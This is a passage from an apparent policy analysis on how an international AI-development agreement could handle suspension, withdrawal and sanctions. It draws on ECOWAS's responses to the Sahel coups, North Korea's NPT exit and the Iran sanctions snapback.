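The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) began in 1975 as a trade bloc and had fifteen members in 2020. Under a 2001 protocol, its heads of state can suspend a member from decision-making bodies if its democracy breaks down. The suspended state must still pay its dues, and ECOWAS continues to monitor it and help it return to constitutional rule. An AI agreement would need roughly the same arrangement for suspended members.

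The first test of the arrangement came in August 2020, when Mali's army overthrew the elected president. ECOWAS suspended the country, closed borders and stopped financial transfers. It lifted those sanctions in October, after the officers installed a civilian-led interim government. In May 2021 Colonel Assimi Goïta removed the interim leaders, and ECOWAS suspended Mali again.

Goïta's government then proposed delaying elections for up to five years. In January 2022 ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Mali, stopped most trade and froze the Malian state's assets in the regional central bank. Mali began to miss payments on its debt. In July ECOWAS lifted these measures in return for a timetable that would end military rule by March 2024. The promised presidential election did not take place. The sanctions had hurt Mali enough to secure a promise, but ECOWAS gave up its leverage by lifting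 them before Mali had kept that promise.

In Burkina Faso, soldiers seized power in January 2022, and other soldiers overthrew them in September. ECOWAS suspended the country after the first coup but imposed no trade embargo.

ECOWAS reacted much more harshly to the coup in Niger in July 2023. Within days it had closed borders and frozen assets, and Nigeria had cut off electricity that Niger relied on. ECOWAS leaders gave the officers one week to reinstate President Mohamed Bazoum and said they might otherwise use force. The deadline passed, but ECOWAS never sent troops. Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war against themselves. In September the three governments signed a mutual defence pact, the Alliance of Sahel States.

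On January 28, 2024, Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger jointly announced that they were leaving ECOWAS immediately. They called its sanctions inhumane and claimed that foreign powers influenced it. The ECOWAS treaty requires a year's notice, during which a departing member must keep its obligations. In February ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger, citing humanitarian reasons, and urged all three countries to reconsider. They refused, and ECOWAS lost more than half its land area when their membership ended on January 29, 2025.

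Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that the three governments left "to save face" after their suspensions. That was probably part of the reason, but the timing suggests that the embargoes and the threat of invasion mattered more. Mali had been under its second suspension for more than two and a half years when it announced that it would leave. All three also stayed in the African Union, which had suspended them but had neither imposed its own embargo nor threatened to invade.

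Blaming the organization is a common tactic. In *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book "Exit from International Organizations"* (2025), an interview with Davin Khan, Vabulas compared it to Russia's attempt to present its departure from the Council of Europe as the Council's fault. The three Sahel governments did the same in September 2025, when they announced they would leave the International Criminal Court and accused it of neo-colonial justice. According to Vabulas, the court said it had not received formal notice.

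Leaving ECOWAS has hurt the three countries less than it might have. ECOWAS asked its remaining members to keep admitting the three countries' citizens and goods under the old rules until the two sides could agree on new ones. This also served ECOWAS's own interests, since ports in Senegal, Ivory Coast and Benin earn money from trade with their landlocked neighbours. The three countries also still share a currency with five ECOWAS members. By the summer of 2025, all three military rulers had secured new five-year terms. The three countries were still outside ECOWAS in the spring of 2026.

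Bazoum was among those hurt most by Niger's departure from ECOWAS. In December 2023 the ECOWAS court ordered Niger to release him, and Niger ignored the order. After Niger left, ECOWAS could no longer argue that Niger was obliged, as a member, to obey the court.

If ECOWAS had done less and accepted the coups, it would have given up its own rule and perhaps encouraged other officers. But it combined a moderate penalty that the three governments could tolerate with a threat of force that it did not carry out, and the threat gave them a reason to unite. An AI agreement could face the same problem if two or three states broke it at about the same time, because they could supply one another with chips and expertise, making it easier for each to leave.

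ECOWAS was more effective when it acted before a coup had succeeded. In December 2025 soldiers in Benin announced on television that they had removed the president. Nigerian aircraft attacked them the same day, ECOWAS ordered its standby force to deploy, and the coup failed. The comparison with Niger is imperfect, because Benin's president was still free and asked for help, whereas Niger's was a prisoner. But a coup is easier to stop in its first hours than to undo afterwards, and the same is probably true of a training run.

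### Managing breaches or punishing them

Scholars debated the value of such penalties long before these coups. Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, made the best-known case against them in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that treaties seldom authorize sanctions, that members seldom impose them even when authorized to, and that sanctions seldom work when imposed.

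They were particularly doubtful about taking away membership. A treaty organization usually wants every relevant state as a member, and a state that has lost its seat no longer has to attend meetings where others ask it to explain itself. Members have also tended to exclude states more to express general disapproval of a government, as with South Africa under apartheid, than to enforce a particular treaty rule.

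Chayes and Chayes thought that most breaches came from ambiguous treaty language, a lack of money or staff, or the time that large economic changes take, rather than from calculated cheating. Penalties for these problems are useless or harmful. The two recommended what became known as the managerial approach: regular reports, verification, technical help, and a continuing demand that governments justify what they do. Their approach did not assume that states were naturally virtuous. They thought governments would feel pressure to answer because a modern government needs to be in good standing with a whole network of organizations.

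The costs that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found support the last point, since states do seem to suffer when their reputation for keeping commitments falls. But the same finding makes suspension harder to dismiss, because suspending a state is one of the clearest ways to tell investors and other governments that it is no longer in good standing.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to the managerial school in 1996, in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* They accepted that states comply with most treaties and that enforcement is rare, but argued that this could be because most treaties require little. They measured a treaty's *depth* by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs no enforcement because states gain little by breaking it.

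A cap of 10^30 FLOP would be an extreme example, because a developer would need more than 300 million chips to reach it in 90 days, on the assumptions used earlier. Every government would comply, but no one could infer from that perfect record how they would behave under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

The more a treaty requires of its members, the more a government usually gains by breaking it, so the expected penalty must also grow. Suppose a government values a forbidden model at 100 units, and suspension would deprive it of shared benefits worth 30 units a year. If it is certain to be caught, the suspension must last more than three years and four months to deter it. If it has only a 50% chance of being caught, the suspension must last almost seven years. A government that expects to be readmitted after two years will break the treaty in both cases. The high rate of return among suspended states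 helps organizations that want them back, but it weakens deterrence if governments expect to return without giving up what they gained.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom did not say that the penalty had to be expulsion, or even that the treaty had to provide it. In many of the cases they considered, such as trade and arms races, the other parties can punish a cheater by withdrawing cooperation. One can therefore agree with Chayes and Chayes that removing members is a poor tool and still think that a strict AI cap would need a substantial penalty of some kind.

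The dispute over a Soviet radar station in the 1980s offers some support to each side. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States kept raising the issue, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the station. The treaty had no membership to suspend, and years of questions eventually worked, much as the managerial approach would predict. But Washington had also refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone, so Moscow had something to gain by giving in. It also helped that a new Soviet leadership wanted better relations.

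An AI agreement would produce both kinds of breach. If a small country updates its chip register late because it has only two officials to do the work, technical help is the obvious answer. A secret run above the cap, ordered by a government that knows exactly what it promised, is closer to the case Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had in mind. The six years it took to settle the radar dispute would be far too long for an AI agreement.

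### How far evidence from coups applies to AI

Coups are easy to detect because the people who carry them out announce them on television, so ECOWAS never had to prove that there had been one in Niger. If a member secretly broke a training cap, the others might spend weeks arguing over electricity readings and leaked logs before they could vote, and some would use the doubt as an excuse to abstain. Suspensions for secret breaches would therefore probably be even rarer than suspensions for coups.

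The harm is also different. A coup mainly hurts the people of the country where it happens, and neighbouring governments can wait two or three years for an election. If a state trains a dangerous model, every other member is exposed, and waiting could be disastrous. This should make members more willing to act than they are over a coup, but it could also make them more likely to abandon the agreement and start training such models themselves. ECOWAS members faced no equivalent choice after the coup in Niger.

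Most of the states in the data were also much more vulnerable than the likely defectors from an AI agreement. Mali depended on a regional central bank, and its neighbours could cut off its access. The United States and China also care about investors' opinions, but neither relies on foreign aid or a neighbour's electricity, and both could retaliate against the states that voted to suspend them.

In one respect, though, coups may be an unusually hard test of suspension. A military ruler who gives up power may go to prison or be killed, and an organization can offer or threaten little that would outweigh that risk. A government that complied with an AI agreement would stop a programme but stay in office. Suspension might work better against such a government, unless the government believed its survival depended on finishing the model before a rival did.

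## North Korea's exit from the nuclear non-proliferation regime

A secret breach of a training cap would resemble North Korea's nuclear programme more than a coup. Inspectors suspected that North Korea was hiding nuclear material, but its government refused to let them look and later left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) with their questions unanswered. North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, which has been in force since 1970. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-armed states, which promise to pursue disarmament. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

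### The exit clause

Like the MIRI draft, Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. Unlike the MIRI draft, it requires the party to state what the events were, and it requires only three months' notice to all other parties and the UN Security Council.

The withdrawing state judges for itself whether the events are serious enough, and no body can reject its reasons. The NPT has no council, and the IAEA carries out inspections but does not administer the treaty. The Security Council can respond to a notice, but only with its ordinary powers under the UN Charter, so any permanent member can veto the response. This arrangement was reasonable for states giving up the most powerful weapon in existence. Few of them would have joined if a committee could keep them in the treaty after a hostile neighbour had built a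 bomb.

### The safeguards dispute and the first notice

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) describes what followed. North Korea declared its nuclear material in May 1992, and inspectors soon found that their analysis did not match the declaration. The mismatch suggested that the country had more plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, than it had admitted. The inspectors asked to see two sites that appeared to store nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. It also refused the "special inspection" that the agency demanded in February 1993. The agency had never used this power before, according to the International Peace Institute (2010).

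On March 12, 1993, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT, citing American military exercises with South Korea and what it regarded as bias at the IAEA. On April 1, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply, but the decisive talks were between North Korea and the United States. On June 11, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea announced that it had "suspended the effectuation" of its withdrawal.

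Article X does not provide for pausing a withdrawal, so the two sides could disagree about what the pause meant. According to a summary at the time by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, Western governments considered North Korea a party that was violating its obligations, while North Korea considered itself outside the treaty and said it had held back the effect of its withdrawal only to allow talks with Washington.

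North Korea benefited from the ambiguity. In September 1993 its atomic energy minister wrote, in a letter quoted in a UN document, that it was "more than enough" to let inspectors maintain and replace their equipment. The United States partly accepted this. According to a North Korean statement that the IAEA circulated, the American diplomat Thomas Hubbard said in December 1993 that Washington understood the country's "unique status". That month the IAEA's director general told its Board that such limited access no longer gave any meaningful assurance that the programme was peaceful.

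### The cut in assistance and the 1994 deal

In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that prevented inspectors from examining it in sequence, as they had wanted. That examination would have shown how long the reactor had run and therefore how much plutonium the country might have made. A government that had broken a cap on AI training could destroy the equivalent evidence in minutes by deleting a data centre's logs.

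On June 10 the IAEA's Board suspended all technical assistance to North Korea except medical aid. Three days later North Korea, a member since 1974, left the agency. It was still formally a party to the NPT, and the agency maintained that the safeguards agreement remained binding. North Korea replied that its special position relieved it of any duty to allow inspections. Its treaty obligations outlasted its membership in the agency, as drafters of an AI agreement might want, but nobody could enforce them.

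The cut in assistance probably did little good or harm. The assistance was too small for its loss to change the North Korean government's mind about plutonium. The timing suggests that the cut drove North Korea out of the agency, but the country had already destroyed the evidence and was facing American calls for UN sanctions, so it might well have left anyway. Continuing to help its nuclear scientists while it obstructed inspections would also have been hard to defend to members that complied.

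Former US President Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang later that month and defused the crisis. On October 21, 1994, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors and its plant for extracting plutonium. According to a summary by NTI, an American non-profit, it also agreed to let the IAEA monitor the freeze. The United States agreed to arrange for two power reactors, with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, of a type less suited to making bomb material, and to supply heavy fuel oil in the meantime.

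The deal withheld its most valuable benefit, the key nuclear parts of the new reactors, until North Korea complied fully with its safeguards agreement. This gave North Korea a much stronger reason to cooperate than three months of technical assistance could have, but the reactors were late. The first was supposed to be complete in 2003, but workers did not pour its first concrete until August 2002. Meanwhile, 17 rounds of technical talks failed to settle the old questions about plutonium. The IAEA estimated that checking the original declaration would take three to four years, and North Korea refused to discuss a plan for the work. The freeze itself lasted eight years, with inspectors at Yongbyon throughout.

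### The second withdrawal

In October 2002 the United States said that North Korean officials had acknowledged a secret programme to enrich uranium, another way to make bomb material. North Korea later denied having said so. The international consortium building the reactors stopped the oil deliveries, and on December 12 North Korea told the IAEA that it was ending the freeze. Ten days later it began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras, and on December 27 it ordered the inspectors to leave.

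On January 10, 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It argued that one more day's notice was enough because its 1993 notice had run for all but one day of the required three months. The IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council in February. The Council discussed it on April 9, one day before a new three-month notice would have expired, but took no action, largely because China opposed putting pressure on North Korea.

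North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on October 9, 2006. Within a week the Security Council adopted resolution 1718, which restricted trade in arms, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries. The resolution also demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea carried out five more tests by September 2017. A panel of experts monitored the sanctions until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2024.

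### Was the withdrawal valid?

North Korea's claim that it owed only one day's notice is weak. The notice period gives the other parties time to respond, and they would lose that time if a government could save up an old notice and use it whenever it liked. The events that North Korea cited in 2003 were also partly new. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, lists them as hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution, which the Board had adopted only days before the announcement. If new events require a new statement, they presumably require a new notice too. The general law of treaties lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, and the simplest reading of what happened in June 1993 is that North Korea did so, although it did not call this a revocation.

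This argument may only show that North Korea left too early. If the January announcement counted as a new notice, the withdrawal took effect on April 10, 2003, and the tests from 2006 onwards did not violate the NPT. To conclude that North Korea never left, one must argue either that the announcement was too defective to start the notice period, or that a state already in breach may not use the exit clause to escape the consequences. Article X does not contain this restriction on states in breach. The restriction would also be awkward to apply, since a state accused of cheating could never leave unless someone cleared it.

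According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, other parties do not recognize the withdrawal as legally valid. However, they have never ruled on it collectively. At a preparatory meeting in 2003, the chair avoided a debate by taking custody of North Korea's nameplate, and later meetings used similar methods. The number of parties to the treaty depends on whether the withdrawal was valid. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* counts 191, which appears to include North Korea, while Finke counts 190.

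The parties had good reasons to leave open whether North Korea was still a party to the NPT. If they had ruled that it was out, they would have accepted its reasons for leaving and released it from inspection. Ruling that it was still in would have committed governments to treating it as a party in breach, when several of them hoped to negotiate its return. In September 2005 North Korea promised to return to the NPT at an early date, but it never did. The disadvantage of leaving the question open is that neither a state that withdraws in future nor the remaining parties can tell how those parties would respond.

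### Proposals to hold a leaver to its obligations

The Security Council dealt with several of these gaps in Resolution 1887, which it adopted unanimously in September 2009. The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay. It affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, and it encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear material and equipment if a buyer left or broke its safeguards agreement. The resolution did not require suppliers to do so, and it did not take away the right to withdraw.

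Governments have proposed similar ideas at NPT meetings. *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), by the eleven mostly European states in the Vienna Group of Ten, proposes that anything a state acquired for peaceful purposes while a party should stay under IAEA safeguards, or substitute "fallback" safeguards, after it leaves. It also calls for every diplomatic effort to change the state's mind, including attention to its legitimate security needs. *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026), by the twelve states from several regions in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, likewise recommends that safeguards continue and that suppliers be able to reclaim equipment.

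Holding a withdrawing state responsible for earlier breaches is the least controversial of these proposals, because customary law already provides for it. This preserves legal claims against the state but does not give any court jurisdiction to hear them. Continued safeguards would change more, because the standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state is a party to the NPT, so a valid withdrawal ends the inspectors' general right of access. An older type of agreement, which covers particular facilities, does not depend on the NPT. North Korea accepted one in 1977 for a research reactor and another small installation. An AI agreement could similarly attach inspection rights to each shipment of chips, in a contract that continued after the buyer left the agreement.

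A right to reclaim equipment would have achieved little in North Korea. The Soviet Union had helped with the early nuclear complex, but North Korea itself built the reactor that caused the dispute, in a programme that began in 1979. Most countries import their advanced AI chips, so a similar right would cover more of what they need for a forbidden training run. It would cover much less in the United States, which designs most such chips, or in China, which increasingly makes its own. The supplier would also need a way to recover chips from a government that refused to return them. The MIRI draft goes further by requiring a departing state to give up its large clusters wherever the chips came from.

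Many non-aligned states have resisted new conditions on withdrawal. They regard Article X as part of the original bargain and object to taking on further duties while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. Smaller parties to an AI agreement could make the same complaint if the strictest exit terms applied to countries that import chips.

### The 2026 review conference

NPT parties meet about every five years to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document by consensus. The United Nations expected the conference of April and May 2026 to consider withdrawal from the treaty, among other subjects. The conference ended on May 22 without agreeing on a final document, so it adopted none of the proposals on withdrawal.

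Iran was the main reason the 2026 NPT review conference failed. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the final draft stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under safeguards. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and did not put the draft to a decision. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also failed. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time and argues that these conferences should not focus on such issues.

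Viet then tried to get agreement at least on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Russia had also pushed to delete a passage on North Korea's weapons programme, over South Korea's objections. The Arms Control Association reported that the first revision of the draft had dropped a clause expressing concern about the programme, and that several parties objected that this weakened the document. Dozens of states issued their own statement of concern, but without a final document the conference took no position on North Korea, the only state that had ever announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

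Iran has repeatedly threatened to leave the NPT, including over the return of UN sanctions in 2025. It was still a party when the conference met, and its ambassador, Reza Najafi, addressed the delegates on April 29. As of December 5, 2026, it does not appear to have given notice of withdrawal.

### What the exit clause and the notice period changed

If the NPT had prohibited withdrawal, North Korea would probably have built the same weapons in open violation of the treaty. Its important breaches came earlier, when it concealed plutonium while it was a party and expelled the inspectors two weeks before it invoked Article X, the exit clause. Critics can fault Article X for letting North Korea escape punishment, since it had been in non-compliance for almost ten years when it announced its withdrawal, and the Security Council imposed no penalty for the announcement. But the sanctions of 2006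 did not depend on North Korea's membership, because the Council can act against any state that threatens peace.

Article X, the treaty's withdrawal clause, gave North Korea a legal argument, which helped governments that wanted to avoid a confrontation. This is a drawback, but a smaller one than letting a violator go unpunished. China would have had strategic reasons to protect North Korea in 2003 even without Article X.

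Defenders of the clause can point out that the three-month notice period gave the United States and North Korea a deadline for talks in 1993, which they met with a day to spare. But those talks produced only a pause in North Korea's withdrawal. The Agreed Framework came 16 months later, after North Korea had removed the fuel, left the IAEA and come close to a war with the United States. During the pause, North Korea used its "unique status" to limit inspections while it destroyed the evidence.

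The deal might not have happened without the notice period, and eight years without new plutonium from Yongbyon was a considerable achievement. But the notice period helped because the United States had something to offer and North Korea was willing to bargain. In early 2003, another three months passed after the announcement, and no agreement followed.

Drafters of an AI agreement could prevent some of this by letting a state revoke its withdrawal notice but not suspend it, and by requiring a full new notice period if the state later tries to withdraw again. They could also specify that all inspection rights continue until withdrawal takes effect, so that no state could claim a special status in the meantime.

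### Three months and a training run

North Korea conducted its first nuclear test three years and nine months after announcing its withdrawal. A country that already had a large AI data centre could finish training a forbidden model before a three-month notice period expired. On the assumptions used earlier, 100,000 chips would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, so three such runs would fit into the notice period. The largest sites now have several hundred thousand chips. With 400,000 chips, a run of 10^27 operations would take 72 days, and newer chips would shorten that.

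Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI agreement, mainly to let parties respond to competition from outside it rather than to help catch cheats. In his scenario, a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train at the permitted limit and starts to build a data centre. A party that fears being overtaken must be able to leave in time to stay ahead, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A longer notice period would leave that party bound while the outsider caught up.

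The parties that stay, by contrast, want a long warning, especially if the departing state already has its chips in place and doesn't need time to build. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so even a few months of unobserved training could change which country was ahead. Extending the notice period from three months to four, or to the twelve in the MIRI draft, would help the remaining parties only if inspectors could stay and check that the chips were not training a forbidden model. If the departing government expelled the inspectors first, as North Korea did, a longer notice period would only extend the time during which the training was unlawful.

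An agreement could therefore start the notice period only once inspectors had confirmed that the departing state's large clusters were idle. A government that wanted to leave for political reasons could accept this, although it would reduce its AI services. One that kept its chips running and refused to admit inspectors would still be a party in breach, however long ago it had announced its departure, and the other members could respond without waiting for a set date.

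## Iran and the automatic return of sanctions

North Korea escaped any penalty for announcing its withdrawal in 2003 largely because China opposed pressuring it in the Security Council. When six governments later negotiated with Iran over its nuclear programme, they wanted a penalty that Iran's friends could not veto.

Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. Together they restricted Iran's trade in nuclear and missile technology and conventional arms, along with related finance and transport. In July 2015 China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union agreed with Iran on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran would remove two thirds of its centrifuges for enriching uranium, give up 98% of its enriched uranium and accept closer inspection. In return, the others would lift sanctions.

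Lifting the sanctions was risky because they were the other parties' main leverage over Iran. Russia or China could veto any new resolution to restore them, as FDD (2020), a Washington institute critical of the deal, pointed out. The Security Council could have granted relief for a year at a time, but then the United States could have ended it by vetoing the renewal, even if Iran had complied. Weller (2020), in *The Controversy about the Iranian Nuclear Sanctions Snapback*, explains that the remaining restrictions would expire on a fixed schedule so that Iran could be sure no state would obstruct their removal.

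### How the snapback worked

The solution was a *snapback*, a mechanism that automatically restores lifted sanctions unless a vote stops it. The UN Security Council adopted it unanimously in resolution 2231, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

The process begins when a state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". The state does not have to prove this, and no court or inspector has to agree. The Council must then vote within 30 days on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief, rather than one to restore the sanctions. If no member submits such a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the draft fails, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.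 The complaining state can halt the process before then by reporting that the problem is over.

A Security Council resolution of this kind needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. In an ordinary vote on sanctions, the states seeking to impose them must meet that requirement, and a single veto could protect Iran. Under the snapback, the requirement falls on the states that want to continue sanctions relief, so one permanent member could end the relief even if the other fourteen members voted to continue it.

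The mechanism could penalize only Iran. Iran could complain about other participants, but a successful complaint would have restored the sanctions on Iran. Its one remedy for another state's breach was to stop keeping its own commitments, and the resolution notes Iran's statement that it would do so if the sanctions returned.

### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018, while Iran was still complying, and soon reimposed its own sanctions. About a year later Iran began to exceed the agreed limits in response. In August 2020 the United States asked the Council to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran that was due to expire in October, but only the Dominican Republic voted with it. On August 20 the United States tried to use the snapback instead.

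Under the resolution, only a "JCPOA participant State" can trigger the snapback, and the text lists the participants by name, including the United States. In *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*, Craft (2020) set out the US argument that this list was "fixed in content and fixed over time". The deal was a political arrangement, not a treaty, so in the US view leaving it broke no law and forfeited no rights.

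This reading had some support in the text. The Congressional Research Service (2020), which advises the US Congress, noted that the resolution did not cover what happened if one of these governments stopped carrying out the deal, and that the deal had no withdrawal clause. But the United States had announced in 2018 that it was ending its participation. Weller adds that the snapback existed to enforce the deal, and that only current participants could use the dispute procedure meant to come first. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also cited the principle of "clean hands", under which a state that has acted illegally may not accuse another of illegal conduct. That argument is weaker, because it assumes that leaving a non-binding deal was illegal.

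Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the American move. The Council's president, the Indonesian ambassador, was "not in the position to take further action" without a consensus, according to Reuters' *UN council president says no further action on US sanctions move* (2020). The Council therefore never held the vote that the resolution required. In September the United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost every other government ignored the announcement, and the arms embargo expired on schedule.

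Weller observes that Washington could easily have ended the deal by remaining a participant and using the snapback. The drafters had removed the need for a majority to restore the sanctions, but other governments still had to accept that the process had begun.

### The European attempt of 2025

Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal when they triggered the snapback on August 28, 2025. They had to file their complaint at least 30 days before October 18, when the mechanism would expire.

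Their complaint also followed a war in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites after the IAEA's Board had found Iran in non-compliance. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency later that month under a new law, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

The three European governments offered to extend the relief if Iran cooperated with inspectors again, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to negotiations. On September 9, twelve days into the 30-day period, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo covering all the country's nuclear facilities, including those that had been bombed. The Europeans still wanted actual access, and France complained that Iran would not disclose where it kept about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium.

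On September 19 the Council voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so the three Western permanent members didn't need their vetoes. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on September 28.

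Holding the vote on continuing relief, rather than on restoring sanctions, still changed the outcome. Nine members opposed continued relief. That would have been just enough votes to pass an ordinary resolution restoring the sanctions, but Russia or China would almost certainly have vetoed it.

### A penalty that two great powers do not recognize

Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes two legal positions on whether the old sanctions on Iran have returned. Russia and China hold that the Europeans had no standing to complain and that resolution 2231 expired completely on October 18, 2025. Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Most other members hold that the complaint was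 valid and all the old sanctions are in force. France told the Council in June 2026 that the UN Secretariat and the IAEA also treated the old resolutions as restored, according to a United Nations transcript.

Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from formally returning, but they could obstruct enforcement. A committee of Security Council members is supposed to oversee the sanctions with help from a panel of experts. According to Security Council Report, in April 2026 Russia and China opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for the panel. In September the committee still had neither a chair nor a panel, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

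The dispute also disrupted Security Council work unrelated to Iran. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reports that by August the Council had still not agreed on who would lead its committees for the year, the longest delay of this kind in its history. An analyst at the International Crisis Group told Massoud that Russia was retaliating for the return of the sanctions.

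The restored arms embargo may already have failed at least once. A VOA editorial, which presents the views of the US government, alleges that Russia supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026.

### Inspections and enrichment since the sanctions returned

Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated in November 2025, after the IAEA's Board passed a resolution criticizing Iran. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. A ceasefire followed in April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead, but Iran did not let inspectors into the bombed sites.

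On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Iranian officials responded that they would allow inspections again only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) noted that new sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them. The 2015 negotiators had tried to solve this problem with the snapback, but it could be used only once and was no longer available.

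*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the quarter before the Board's November meeting. The IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's most sensitive material since June 2025. Its last figure was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% used in weapons. If enriched further, that would be enough for as many as ten bombs.

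Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence whether it is enriching uranium now. The 2025 bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. But Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that Iran had declared another plant at Isfahan the day before the attacks began, and that the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. If enrichment has stopped, the bombing is a more likely cause than the sanctions.

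In November Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible for the interruption of inspections meant blaming "the victim rather than the aggressor", according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) reports that early in December Iran's nuclear chief said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country, that the Supreme Leader had not authorized talks, and that he expected Iranian experts to rebuild the damaged installations. Press TV is Iranian state media, so these reports are better evidence of the government's position than of conditions at the sites.

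The snapback restored UN sanctions, at least for governments that recognize it, but Iran did not return to compliance. Iran had suspended cooperation with inspectors two months before the Europeans complained, so the mechanism cannot fairly be blamed for the loss of inspections. Two wars also make its effect hard to isolate. Iran had been under severe American sanctions since 2018, so the UN measures added less pressure than they would have in 2015. Iran made its clearest concession, the Cairo agreement, during the 30 days when it could still hope to avoid the UN sanctions, and once they returned, the Europeans had little left to threaten.

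### Letting access to chips lapse

An AI agreement could similarly reverse the default. Suppose the twelve states in the opening example share a chip programme, and each member's right to deliveries lapses after six months unless eight of the other eleven vote to continue it. A complaint could trigger an earlier vote.

If the rule instead required eight votes to suspend deliveries, four members could protect a defector by refusing to vote for suspension. Under the reversed rule, four members could cut off a member that had done nothing wrong. A higher threshold would let an even smaller group do this, and under a consensus rule a single member could end anyone's supply. With a threshold of six votes out of eleven, the two rules would give the same result unless some members abstained. Under the reversed rule, abstentions would count against the accused, which might be useful because a small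 state that was afraid to vote against a powerful defector, like those that abstained in 1939, could help to suspend it by not voting.

The deadline would also have to be much shorter than 30 days, because 10,000 chips could reach ten times the MIRI cap in that time. The programme could halt deliveries as soon as it received a serious complaint and hold the vote within a week. But a halt would not affect chips the defector already had, unless those chips needed regularly renewed licences to run.

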